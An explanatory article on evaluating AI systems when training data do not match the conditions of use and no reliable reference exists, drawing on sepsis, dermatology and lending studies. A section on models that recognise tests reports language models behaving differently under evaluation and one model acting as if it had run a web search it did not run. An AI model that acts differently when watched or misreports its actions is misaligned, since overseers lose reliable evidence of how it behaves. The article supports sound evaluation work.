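# Unrepresentative training data and missing ground truth: how to test an AI system without a reliable reference

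## The risk and the ideas needed to test for it

The training data for an artificial intelligence (AI) system are unrepresentative when they differ from the conditions of use, meaning the people, places, times, equipment and tasks involved when the system is in use. For example, a tool for reading X-rays may be trained on images from one large city hospital and then used in rural clinics with older machines. Ground truth is missing when nobody has a trustworthy record of the correct answers, so testers cannot simply count how often the system is right.

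The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) treats unrepresentative data and missing ground truth as a single risk. Appendix B of its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) lists fourteen risks that are either new with AI or greater than in traditional software. The first is that the data used to build a system "may not be a true or appropriate representation" of its context or intended use, and that the ground truth "may either not exist or not be available".

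With ordinary software such as a payroll program, a tester can work out the correct tax on a salary from the published rules and compare it with the program's figure. Developers mostly use AI for jobs where nobody can write such rules down, so the data serve as the specification. If the data come from the wrong setting, the specification does too, and if nobody has the right answers, the tester has nothing to compare the system's output with. Appendix B contains no procedure for either problem. NIST meant the whole framework to be "outcome-focused and non-prescriptive", so testers have to choose their own method.

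NIST released the framework for voluntary use on 26 January 2023 and is now rewriting it, according to its *AI Risk Management Framework* web page. The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), issued that July, called for the revision, but only to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change. That instruction does not affect the entry on data and ground truth. In August 2026 NIST's *Executive Summary* page still described the new version as in progress, and none had appeared by early December, so the 2023 wording stands. *AI by any other name?* (Dickey, 2026) reports that an executive order of 29 September 2026 directed agencies to replace "AI" with "SI", for superintelligence, so newer federal guidance may use the new term. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017) page, updated on 30 September, still lists the framework under its old name.

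### What a held-out test measures

Many AI systems learn from labelled examples. Each example pairs an input, x, with an answer, y, called its label, such as an X-ray with "pneumonia" or a loan application with "repaid". The model contains adjustable numbers called parameters. A training program feeds in an input, compares the model's output with the label, and shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this over the whole collection many times. Nobody specifies which features of the input matter, so the model learns whatever regularities help to reproduce the labels, including accidental ones.

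A model with enough parameters can memorise its training examples, so that it does perfectly on them and badly on anything new. Developers therefore set aside some of the data before training, often about a fifth, and score the finished model only on these held-out cases. This is a good test of memorisation, and its margin of error is known. A score of 90% on 1,000 held-out cases is accurate to within about two percentage points, provided the cases are drawn at random from the population that matters.

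Held-out cases come from the same source as the training cases, so they have the same gaps and oddities. Suppose that a hospital treats only adults, and that its X-ray model scores 90% on held-out images. A clinic where one patient in five is a child then adopts the model. Even if the model stays 90% accurate on the clinic's adults, its accuracy on children could be anything from 0% to 100%, because neither the training set nor the held-out set includes children. Its overall accuracy at the clinic could therefore be anywhere from 72% to 92%. Testing it on ten thousand more adults from the hospital would make the 90% estimate more precise but would not narrow that range. Statisticians say that such a quantity is not identifiable, meaning that the available data and assumptions do not determine its value, and more of the same data would not change that.

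NIST (2023) asks that accuracy figures always come with test sets "representative of conditions of expected use" and details of the test method. Even a high held-out score does not meet this request if it is reported without any account of where the test cases came from.

### Ground truth and the reference standard

Ground truth is the correct answer for a case, against which a tester would ideally judge the system's output. A reference standard is what the tester uses in practice instead. In tuberculosis screening, for example, the ground truth is whether the patient has the disease, while the reference standard might be the verdict of three radiologists who looked at the patient's X-ray, which can be wrong. NIST takes its definition of accuracy from an international standard, and it covers both by referring to closeness to "the true values or the values accepted as being true".

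People who work with AI often call the labels in a dataset "ground truth", but labels nearly always record a reference standard, which can differ from the truth. Mistakes in that standard distort the model's score. If 5% of the labels in a yes-or-no test are wrong, a model that is always right will score 95%, while one that has learned to reproduce every label, including the wrong ones, will score 100%.

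### Three kinds of distribution shift

Distribution shift is any difference between the data that developers built or tested a system on and the data it meets in use. A little notation helps to say what exactly has changed. Let p(x) stand for how common each input is and p(y) for how common each answer is. Then p(y|x) is the probability of an answer given the input, and p(x|y) describes the inputs that typically go with a given answer. The probability of meeting a particular input together with a particular answer splits in two ways:

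p(x, y) = p(x) × p(y|x) = p(y) × p(x|y)

*Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) describes the three standard kinds of shift as changes to one factor in a product while the other stays fixed.

In covariate shift, p(x) changes but p(y|x) does not. The mix of inputs is different, but the right answer for each input stays the same. *The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks using Reinforcement Learning and AI* (2025) gives the example of a traffic light controller whose input is the number of vehicles in each lane. When traffic volumes change, these counts drift away from those in the training data.

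In label shift, p(y) changes and p(x|y) does not. For example, a much larger share of patients who see a doctor about a cough have influenza in January than in July, but influenza looks much the same in both months. Label shift is easy to confuse with covariate shift because the mix of inputs also changes (more patients have a fever with their cough in January, for instance). Unlike in covariate shift, p(y|x) changes too, so a patient with the same cough is more likely to have influenza in January. A tester who mistakes one shift for the other will apply the wrong correction.

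Concept shift is a change in p(y|x) while p(x) stays the same, so the right answer for the same input changes. A price that made a flat "expensive" twenty years ago may make it a bargain today. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* links concept shift to categories that people define relative to a frame of reference, as "expensive" is.

A single real-world change can cause more than one kind of shift. A new road, for example, may cause both covariate shift and concept shift, because it can change the vehicle counts at a junction and also make the same counts lead to very different traffic over the next few minutes. *A generalized approach to label shift* (2025) describes a mixed case in which the share of each answer changes differently for different values of some known feature. An outbreak confined to schoolchildren would be an example, because illness becomes more common at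 certain ages while ill and healthy people of any given age look as they did before.

The usual definition of concept shift also doesn't apply to inputs that never occurred in the old data, because it compares the right answer for the same input before and after the shift. *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025) treats this definition as ill-defined wherever old and new inputs don't overlap, and replaces it with a comparison between pairs of old and new inputs, matched so that the total distance between them is as small as possible. This fixes the mathematical problem, but to judge how the model performs on children, the clinic still needs either labelled X-rays of children or an assumption that children resemble adults in the ways that matter.

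### Why one accuracy figure is not enough

Shifts affect some measures of performance more than others, and a serious shift may not show up in accuracy, the share of cases the system gets right. For example, a model might screen 1,000 patients, of whom 100 are ill.

| | Model raises an alarm | Model raises no alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Healthy | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 180 | 820 | 1,000 |

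Prevalence is the share of cases that truly have the condition, here 100 in 1,000, or 10%. Sensitivity is the share of ill patients the model detects, here 90 of 100, or 90%. Specificity is the share of healthy patients for whom it raises no alarm, here 810 of 900, or 90%. Accuracy is the share of all patients it classifies correctly, here 900 of 1,000, which is also 90%. But only 90 of its 180 alarms are correct, so a doctor who acts on an alarm has an even chance of treating a healthy person. The share of alarms that are correct is called positive predictive value or precision. A model that never raised an alarm would also be 90% accurate, but it would miss every ill patient.

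The same model would face label shift in a general screening programme where 1% of people are ill and its sensitivity and specificity stay at 90%. Among 1,000 people, it would catch 9 of the 10 who are ill and wrongly flag 99 of the 990 who are healthy. Accuracy would still be exactly 90%, but the share of alarms that are right would fall from one in two to one in twelve. This change would not be visible from accuracy alone, so a test report needs to give the prevalence, sensitivity and specificity separately.

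### Why the two problems compound

All of these figures depend on knowing who is really ill. Without that knowledge, the tester sees only the bottom row of the table, which gives the number of alarms.

Suppose the screening model moves to a new town and its alarms rise from 180 per 1,000 patients to 260. One explanation is that illness is twice as common there. With 200 people ill and the model working as well as before, it would catch 180 of them and wrongly flag 80 of the 800 healthy people, for 260 alarms. Another explanation is that illness is no more common than before, but the model works less well with the new town's equipment. It would then catch 90 of the 100 ill people and wrongly flag 170 of the 900 healthy people, again for 260 alarms. In the first case 69% of the alarms are right, and in the second 35%. The tester can't tell the two cases apart by counting alarms, however long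 the count continues.

Reliable verdicts on fifty randomly chosen alarms would probably show which explanation is correct, since about 35 of the alarms would be right under the first and about 17 under the second. Without a reference, the clinic cannot get these verdicts and has no means of noticing the errors the mismatch causes. The developers' labels are of limited help because they describe the old patients. Ground truth may be missing for several reasons, some easier to remedy than others, but while it is missing, a bad system can produce the same records as a good one.

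NIST rightly warns that being unable to measure a risk does not mean the risk is either high or low. In practice, people tend to take a lack of visible errors as a sign that a system works. NIST also cautions that people may assume AI systems work well in all settings, and they have little reason to question that assumption when they cannot see the errors.

A tester can take the work in this order:

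1. Compare the training and test data with the conditions of use.
2. Find out what kind of reference exists, and how far to trust it.
3. If the reference has to come from fallible experts, collect several independent judgements and allow for their errors.
4. If there are too many cases for experts, use AI judges (models that grade another system's output against stated criteria) and check them against a small set of trusted labels, made with particular care.
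5. If no labels come back from use, estimate accuracy from what is observable and state the assumptions behind the estimate.
6. If nobody knows the right answer, test for properties that any right answer must have.
7. Decide whether to release the system, and keep monitoring it afterwards, a subject on which NIST published a separate report in 2026.

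## Checking whether the training and test data match the conditions of use

The tester should write down the conditions of use before looking at any data. The description should give shares wherever possible. "Adults and children" is too vague to check against a dataset, but "one patient in five is under 16" is precise enough. For the rural clinic that adopts a city hospital's X-ray model, appointment records would supply the ages and an inventory would supply the machines. A few days of watching the staff would show which patients they really send for an X-ray. Set beside the hospital's data, the result might look like this (the figures are invented):

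| | Clinic (conditions of use) | Hospital (training and test data) |
|---|---|---|
| Patients under 16 | 20% | 0% |
| Images from portable machines | 70% | 5% |
| Patients with pneumonia | 5% | 30% |
| Date of images | From 2026 | 2017–2021 |
| Who acts on the output | A nurse deciding whom to refer | A radiologist deciding which image to read first |

The hospital has no images of children, so the clinic must either obtain some labelled ones or not use the model on children. Portable machines took 50 of every 1,000 hospital images, which is enough for a rough score on those images alone. The clinic can adjust for the lower rate of pneumonia with simple arithmetic, but this relies on an assumption it needs to check. The difference in the last row may matter most, although it would never show up in a statistical comparison. A missed case does more harm at the clinic because the nurse may send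 home anyone the model clears, whereas the radiologist eventually looks at every image.

A chatbot's inputs are harder to describe because people can type anything. *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation* (Rajkomar, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2026) shows one way to describe them. The researchers took 18,707 consumer questions from six public health benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions for scoring and comparing models. They used a language model, GPT-5.2, to tag each question for 16 attributes, including the person's age group, the topic and what the person wanted. Two physicians reviewed a sample of 80 questions and found 97% of the tags reasonable.

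Questions about managing a chronic disease made up 5.5% of the total, while chronic conditions are the main reason for 39% of visits to doctors' offices in the US. Preventive care made up 2.7% of questions but accounts for 23% of visits. Laboratory results appeared in 5.2% of questions, although patients increasingly ask chatbots to explain them. Only 73 questions involved suicidal thoughts, and just 9 of those came from the newest group of benchmarks, the one that includes back-and-forth conversations.

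The mismatch is probably real, but its size is uncertain because visits to doctors are only a proxy for chatbot use, and people may well take different problems to a chatbot. Logs of real health chats would be a better comparison. Rajkomar and colleagues also did not measure whether models do worse on the kinds of question missing from the benchmark. They argue that a good benchmark score gives no evidence of how well models answer those questions.

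### Tracing how the data were collected

Next, the tester needs to know who collected each dataset, from whom, when and with what equipment, and which cases were later removed. These details are the most likely to reveal the cause of a mismatch.

One common cause of a mismatch is convenience sampling, or taking whatever cases are easiest to get. WildChat is a public collection of a million chatbot conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its creators offered free access to ChatGPT to people who agreed to let them publish the chats, so people with private questions had good reason not to take part. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) measured how much such differences matter. They had five newer OpenAI models write a new final reply to about 100,000 of these conversations, counted 19 kinds of bad behaviour, and compared the rates with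 those in real ChatGPT traffic. For 95% of the comparisons, the WildChat rate was within a factor of about 11 of the real one. That is accurate enough to tell common failures from rare ones, since the rates spanned four orders of magnitude, but far too inaccurate for a decision that depends on whether a failure rate has doubled.

WildChat also shows the effect of outdated data. Six of the 19 categories mostly concern agentic work, in which a model uses tools and carries out tasks in several steps. The WildChat conversations contain little agentic work, and prediction errors were about 37 times larger for these categories than for the rest. The comparison cannot fully separate the effect of the chats' age from that of the choice of volunteers, but the errors were largest where use has changed most, which suggests that age is the cause.

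Data from one site or device can also mislead because the same model score may mean different things in different places. Epic Systems, which supplies record-keeping software to US hospitals, has a model that scores patients from 0 to 100 for their risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of the model's second version at four health systems. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan would have needed an alarm threshold of 14, and Emory Healthcare one of 37. A hospital that copied its threshold from elsewhere could get far too many alarms or far too few. Each system had tuned the model on its own past patients, so some of the difference may come from the tuning.

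Missing subgroups are easier to spot if the tester has a list to check against. Only 39 of the 18,707 health questions were about malaria and 25 were about tuberculosis, though the two diseases kill over 1.8 million people a year. Questions mentioning a child made up 6.4% of the total, and those mentioning someone over 65 made up 4.6%. The age figures are minimums, since many people ask about a child or an elderly parent without giving an age.

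The hardest cause to find is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label only in the training data. Suppose the city hospital uses its portable X-ray machine for patients too sick to leave their beds. A model can score well by recognising images from that machine instead of signs of pneumonia, and at the clinic it would flag healthy people as having pneumonia.

The first version of Epic's sepsis model had something close to a shortcut. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, its developers timed the start of sepsis by clinicians' actions, such as ordering antibiotics. The model also used antibiotics as an input, so an antibiotic order was a strong clue to the label. But an alarm that sounds after the doctor has started treatment is of little use. Wong and colleagues list this input among the possible reasons for the first version's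 poor results elsewhere.

A dataset's history reveals only what somebody recorded. Shortcuts hardly ever appear in it, because nobody put them there on purpose.

### Comparing the inputs

A tester who has unlabelled inputs from the conditions of use can compare them with the test data. A two-sample test gives the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if both sets came from the same source. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is a common choice for a single numerical feature such as age. For every age, the tester calculates the share of patients at or below that age in each dataset, then finds the largest gap between the two shares. At the clinic 20% of patients are under 16 and at the hospital none are, so the gap is at least 20 percentage points.

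With 100 patients in each dataset, a gap has to reach about 19 points to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. With 10,000 in each, 2 points is enough. A report should therefore give the size of the gap, because a significance test can flag trivial differences in huge samples and miss serious ones in small samples. Anyone who tests fifty features at the 5% level should also expect two or three false alarms, even if none of them differs between the datasets.

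Checking one feature at a time misses differences in how features combine. Two hospitals might have the same ages and the same machines, but only one of them might use portable machines mainly for its oldest patients. A classifier that learns to tell the datasets apart can pick this up:

1. Take 2,000 inputs from the test data and 2,000 from the conditions of use, and label each with its source.
2. Train a classifier on half of them to guess the source.
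3. Score it on the other half. Pure guessing gets 50%, and chance alone will seldom push the score above about 52%.
4. If the score is higher, find out which features the classifier relied on, and look at the inputs it placed most confidently.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI ran a similar check on language model tests by having GPT-5.2 classify transcripts as tests or real use. It labelled 98.9–100% of the transcripts from six kinds of standard evaluation as tests, but only 5.38% of real ChatGPT conversations. The telltale signs were mostly in the format, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py.

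A classifier can pick up differences that have no effect on performance, so a high score is a reason to investigate but does not prove that the system will fail. A score near 50% means only that this classifier found no difference. Neither method uses the correct answers, so both will miss concept shift, and if the inputs differ, neither can distinguish covariate shift from label shift.

### Scoring subgroups separately

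With labels, the tester can also measure the model's performance separately for each important group. For a model that ranks patients by risk, the usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen ill patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is a perfect ranking.

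Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the second version of Epic's model on 198,494 hospital visits at Mass General Brigham, a Boston-based health system, without showing clinicians the scores. The model's AUROC was 0.89 overall, but only 0.75 for patients admitted through the emergency department, who made up about three-quarters of the sepsis cases. The lower figure is the relevant one for a doctor deciding which admitted patients to worry about. The overall figure is probably higher because 68% of all visits were by people who came to the emergency department and went home, very few of whom had sepsis. Ranking a septic patient above one of them is easy, and these easy comparisons dominate the overall figure.

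The tester should choose the groups from the description of the conditions of use before seeing any scores, and report each group's size and margin of error. In *Closing the AI generalization gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences*, Rikhye, Loh and colleagues (2024) tested a model that identifies skin conditions from photographs. They found no link between its accuracy and patients' skin type. But only 53 of the patients photographed by clinicians had one of the two darkest skin types. The model was right for 62% of them (margin of error 49% to 74%), compared with about 66% of patients with lighter skin. These figures are consistent with a true gap of 15 points. Measuring accuracy to within five points would have required about 360 such patients.

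Subgroup scores cannot help with groups that are absent from the data, or with groups that nobody recorded.

### Testing at a site that supplied no training data

Running a model at a new site, which researchers call external validation, tests for many differences at once, including ones the tester never thought of. One of the best-known examples is a test of the first version of Epic's sepsis model, which hundreds of US hospitals were already using. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), Wong, Otles and colleagues reviewed 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults at Michigan Medicine between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays, or 7%.

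Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, but at Michigan it was 0.63. With the alarm set at a score of 6, the model raised alarms in 6,971 hospital stays, and only 12% of these were right. It still missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases. It identified just 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, the group an early warning could have helped most.

The reference standard had changed along with the hospital. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, told the University of Michigan that Epic had taken its labels from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and had timed sepsis from the moment a clinician acted. The Michigan team used a definition closer to those of US government health agencies and excluded scores from after clinicians had intervened. Singh said that the two groups defined the onset of sepsis differently, not that Epic's analysis was wrong.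 The fall from Epic's figures to 0.63 therefore reflects both different patients and a different reference standard.

A tester can separate the two by evaluating the model on the same patients under several definitions. Dutta and colleagues did this with three standard definitions of sepsis and got AUROCs of 0.85, 0.89 and 0.94 from identical model scores. That spread is nearly as wide as the range of 0.82 to 0.92 that Wong and colleagues found between hospitals under a single definition.

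Later work confirmed Michigan's result. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three studies of the first version, covering 922,754 cases, and found an AUROC of 0.65. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that results at individual sites ranged from 0.47 (slightly worse than chance) to 0.83.

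Epic released the second version in 2022. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits, where it beat the first version at all four health systems. At the threshold that caught 60% of cases, 13–26% of its alarms were correct, compared with 7–14% for the first version. But Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count is available, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis in that window. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. If they count as misses, the share of cases caught there falls from 60% to 42%. In August 2025, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first version.

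Results vary so much between hospitals that a good result at one new hospital is weak evidence that the model will work at the next. Wong and colleagues recommend that every hospital test the model on its own patients.

### Separating the mix of cases from other causes

When a system does worse at a new site, the tester needs to know whether the site has a different mix of familiar cases or whether the cases themselves are harder. The effect of a different mix, called label shift, is easy to calculate. Suppose the X-ray model keeps its 90% sensitivity and specificity when it moves from the hospital to the clinic.

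| Per 1,000 patients | Hospital | Clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Ill | 300 | 50 |
| Correct alarms | 270 | 45 |
| Healthy | 700 | 950 |
| False alarms | 70 | 95 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Share of alarms that are right | 270 of 340 (79%) | 45 of 140 (32%) |

In general, if prevalence is π:

share of alarms that are right = (sensitivity × π) ÷ (sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π))

A clinic that knows its prevalence can estimate the share of alarms that will be correct before it switches the model on. The estimate is reliable only if sensitivity and specificity stay the same from one hospital to another, and they may not. In the Wong study, Michigan had a prevalence of 4.1% after the exclusions, a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 83%. These figures imply that 13% of alarms would be correct, which matches the observed share. At MetroHealth, a public hospital in Cleveland, prevalence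 was only 1.8%. With Michigan's sensitivity and specificity, 6% of alarms there would have been correct. The actual figure was 20%, because specificity at MetroHealth was 96%. Wong and colleagues suggest that sepsis is harder to predict in the complex patients whom large referral hospitals treat, though each system's own tuning may also have contributed.

In the dermatology study, Rikhye and colleagues tried to measure the effect of the mix of skin conditions directly. They trained their model on 41,290 cases and tested it on patients from Stanford Health Care, which had supplied none of the training cases. They counted the model as right if its top three suggestions included the diagnosis that a panel of three dermatologists ranked first. It was right in 82.6% of held-out cases from the original sources, but in only about 73% of the Stanford cases that clinicians had photographed. Stanford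 had more skin infections than the original data and fewer cases of conditions such as acne and eczema.

The researchers then drew 500 of those Stanford cases so that the mix of conditions matched the original data. Accuracy rose by ten points to 83.6%, which seemed to explain the whole gap. They concluded that the mix of conditions was the main source of errors, ahead of demographics or who took the photograph.

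The supplementary results make this conclusion less certain. In the reverse test, which drew held-out cases to match Stanford's mix, accuracy fell only to 78.9%. If only the mix had differed, it should have fallen to about 73%. The mix therefore accounts for between four and ten points of the ten-point gap, and the rest may come from Stanford cases being harder to diagnose within each category. Anyone who repeats this experiment should run it in both directions.

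The fix depends on the cause. Adjusting the model's scores to match Stanford's mix of conditions raised accuracy by 4 points on photographs taken by clinicians and 8 points on those taken by patients. Retraining the model with added Stanford examples of the rarer conditions raised accuracy by about 13 points on both.

### Models that recognise a test

A language model may also behave differently in a test if it can tell the test from real use. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that such awareness has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as its developers intend. This awareness can also grow during training. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* described a single training run in which the rate of test awareness rose from 2% in an early version of the model to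 20.6% in a later one.

Williams and colleagues examined the reasoning that GPT-5.2 writes before it answers. The model explicitly reasoned that it was being tested in 26.8% of transcripts from a set of tests for scheming, and in 0.018% of real conversations. These figures cover only what the model wrote down, so they may be too low.

The obvious way to match test data to the conditions of use is to draw it from real traffic. Williams and colleagues take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, remove identifying details, and cut each one off after a user message. The new model writes the next reply, and an AI grader checks it for failures. GPT-5.2 classified 5.12% of the resulting transcripts as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations.

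OpenAI checked the method against about 1.3 million conversations from four model releases between August 2025 and March 2026. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before they looked at the real rates. Where a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 comparable cases, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's usual set of deliberately difficult prompts. But on average it did no better than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model, an assumption that was hard to beat because many rates had barely changed.

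The worst forecast was for how often the model used the web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. Most of the large errors came from differences between the test set-up and the live product. With a perfect copy of the live system, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The test set-up has to match the conditions of use as closely as the questions do.

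That is harder for agents, whose actions depend on files and online services that constantly change. For coding agents, OpenAI had another model simulate the tools' responses, then checked the result with a version of the classifier test. Given one real and one simulated transcript, a GPT-5.4 judge mistook the simulated one for the real one 49.5% of the time, about as often as it would by guessing.

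Tests built on past traffic don't cover the new uses that a more capable model will attract. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations is unlikely to turn up in a sample of one million, so developers also need tests designed for rare and severe failures. OpenAI's sample left out business customers, temporary chats and conversations with attached files. Outside testers don't have access to developers' traffic and must rely on public collections such as WildChat.

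### What EU law will require

In the European Union, part of this work will become a legal duty for providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. The current text of the AI Act, given on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, requires training, validation and testing data to be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, "to the best extent possible", complete and free of errors in view of the system's intended purpose. The data must also reflect the particular geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting of use, as far as the intended purpose requires. Providers may meet these standards with a combination of datasets. They must also examine where the data came from, state what they assume the data measure, and identify gaps that would prevent compliance.

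The Commission's summary on the same page, which has no legal force, omits Article 10's qualifiers and describes the data as "representative, and free of errors". Article 10 sets no numerical threshold for "sufficiently", so a provider will have to justify its data in terms of the intended purpose.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published that July, postponed them. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for systems in the Act's list of high-risk uses, such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The regulation also widens an exception that helps with subgroup testing. Providers of high-risk systems could already process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, where strictly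 necessary to detect and correct bias. The exception now also covers organisations that use high-risk systems, and providers and users of other AI systems.

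## Finding out what kind of reference exists

Once a tester has suitable inputs, they need answers to score the system against. Most datasets include a column of labels, but the column looks much the same however the labels were produced. In a lender's records, "no default" might describe someone who repaid a loan, someone whose first payment is not due yet, or someone who never got a loan. *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues, 2022) quotes an international standard that defines bias as "the degree to which a reference value deviates from the truth". Six questions about the labels will usually reveal such a deviation.

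| Question | If yes | What the tester can still measure |
|---|---|---|
| Does the answer take weeks or months to arrive? | Late answers | Accuracy on cases old enough to have an answer |
| Did an earlier decision determine which cases have an answer? | Selective labels | A range, which random approvals can narrow |
| Can the system's output change what happens? | Altered outcomes | How people fare with and without the system |
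| Does the record show something other than the quantity of interest? | Proxy labels | Accuracy on the proxy, plus a check against a closer measure |
| Do qualified people give different answers? | Disputed answers | Whether the system differs from experts more than they differ from each other |
| Is there a right answer that nobody can check? | Uncheckable answers | Whether the output has properties that any right answer must have |

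The tester should ask all six questions, because several problems can affect the same label. A loan default, for example, takes months to appear, and only approved applicants can default. If the model also sets the interest rate, a high rate may push a borrower into default.

### Answers that arrive late

Late answers are the easiest problem to solve, because the tester only has to wait. The usual mistake is to count a missing answer as a good outcome. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024), a study of small loans in Spain, counted a loan as bad if the borrower fell behind for at least three months in a row, so no loan could count as bad in its first three months.

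Suppose a lender issues 100 loans a month for a year, and 54 of the 900 oldest have gone bad by the end. Dividing by all 1,200 loans gives a bad rate of 4.5%, while dividing by the 900 old enough to have gone bad gives 6%. Even 6% is too low, since a four-month-old loan has barely had time to go bad.

To avoid this, the tester compares the date of each case with the date of its label, works out how long it takes for nearly all labels to arrive, and scores only cases older than that. The score then describes applicants from a year or more ago, so the tester still has to check that today's applicants resemble them. Late labels also mean that new faults are discovered later once a system is in use, and monitoring has to allow for this delay.

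### Answers for selected cases only

*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) named this situation. In its bail example, a court cannot learn whether a defendant would fail to return unless the judge releases that person. Similarly, a hospital may not learn whether a patient had a heart attack unless a doctor ordered the test.

Suppose a lender receives 1,000 applications and approves 600, and 30 of these borrowers default. The default rate among borrowers is 5%. The rate among all applicants also depends on the 400 whom the lender refused. If none of them would have defaulted, it is 30 in 1,000, or 3%. If all of them would have, it is 430 in 1,000, or 43%. In general:

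lowest possible rate = share approved × default rate among the approved

highest possible rate = lowest possible rate + share refused

The lender refused 40% of applicants, and whether they would have defaulted is unknown, so the default rate among all applicants can only be placed within a 40-point range. To narrow the range, the tester needs an assumption or a new kind of data. The details below are invented.

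| What the tester assumes or does | Defaults among the 400 refused | Default rate among all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Assumes nothing | 0–400 | 3–43% |
| Assumes the same risk as approved applicants with a similar credit history | 45 | 7.5% |
| Assumes one to three times that risk | 45–135 | 7.5–16.5% |
| Uses defaults on credit cards | 28–68 | 5.8–9.8% |
| Uses the results of one lenient loan officer | 40–190 | 7–22% |
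| Approves 50 of the 400 at random | About 50–130 | About 8–16% |

The second row rests on the most common assumption, which statisticians call "missing at random". Suppose the lender approved 480 of 600 applicants with a good credit history, of whom 12 (2.5%) defaulted, and 120 of 400 with a poor one, of whom 18 (15%) defaulted. Applying these rates to the refused applicants gives 3 defaults among the 120 with a good history and 42 among the 280 with a poor one. This estimate is wrong if loan officers acted on something not in the file, such as evasive answers in an interview. The method also can't be used for a type of applicant whom officers always refuse, because there are no approved applicants of that type to learn from. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, warn that the standard corrections often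 fail on selective labels even when nothing is missing from the file.

*Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy, 2022) sets out the weaker assumptions behind the next three rows. One is a limit on how risky refused applicants can be compared with similar approved ones, set here at three times the risk.

Another approach uses a second outcome that is known for everyone, such as whether the person defaulted on a credit card. Suppose 12% of refused applicants defaulted on a card, and the card and loan outcomes matched for 95% of approved applicants. If they would also match for 95% of refused applicants, then between 7% and 17% of the refused applicants would have defaulted on the loan.

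The lenient officer helps only if the lender assigns applications to officers at random. Suppose this officer approves 85% of applicants, and 7% of all the officer's applicants are approved and then default. With random assignment, the default rate if the lender approved everyone would be between 7% and 22%, before allowing for chance. The lower figure assumes that none of the rejected 15% would have defaulted, and the higher one assumes that all of them would have.

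Random approval relies least on assumptions. If 10 of the 50 randomly approved applicants default, the estimated default rate for refused applicants is 20%, with a margin of error from roughly 12% to 32%. Fifty loans have cut a range of 40 points to about 8. The cost to the lender is the loss on ten bad loans, minus whatever it earns on the other forty. The lender could reduce this cost by making the loans smaller, but that might change how many people repay.

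Where nobody can run such an experiment, a tester can calculate how wrong an assumption would have to be to change the decision. Suppose the lender could survive a default rate of 10% among all applicants. Up to 70 of the 400 refused applicants could then default, which is 17.5%, or three and a half times the rate among borrowers. Someone who knows the business can judge whether a rate that high is plausible. Similarly, Rambachan and colleagues studied a credit score at a large Australian bank that seemed more accurate for applicants with higher incomes, and calculated how much unrecorded differences would have to matter for this gap to disappear.

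#### Comparing a model with the current decision-makers

Testers usually want to know whether a new model makes better decisions than the people who make them now. D'Amour (2025) explains in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that this comparison needs less of the missing data. Suppose the lender's new model would also approve 600 applicants, but not quite the same ones.

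| | Officers approved | Officers refused |
|---|---|---|
| Model approves | 500 (15 defaulted) | 100 (unknown) |
| Model refuses | 100 (15 defaulted) | 300 (unknown) |

The model and the officers refuse the same 300 people, so any mistaken refusals among them count equally against both. The comparison depends on how many of the 100 people whom the model would approve but the officers refused would default. The default rate among the model's approvals could be anywhere from 2.5% (15 of 600) to 19% (115 of 600), compared with 5% among the officers' approvals. For this comparison, the lender should draw its random approvals only from those 100 people.

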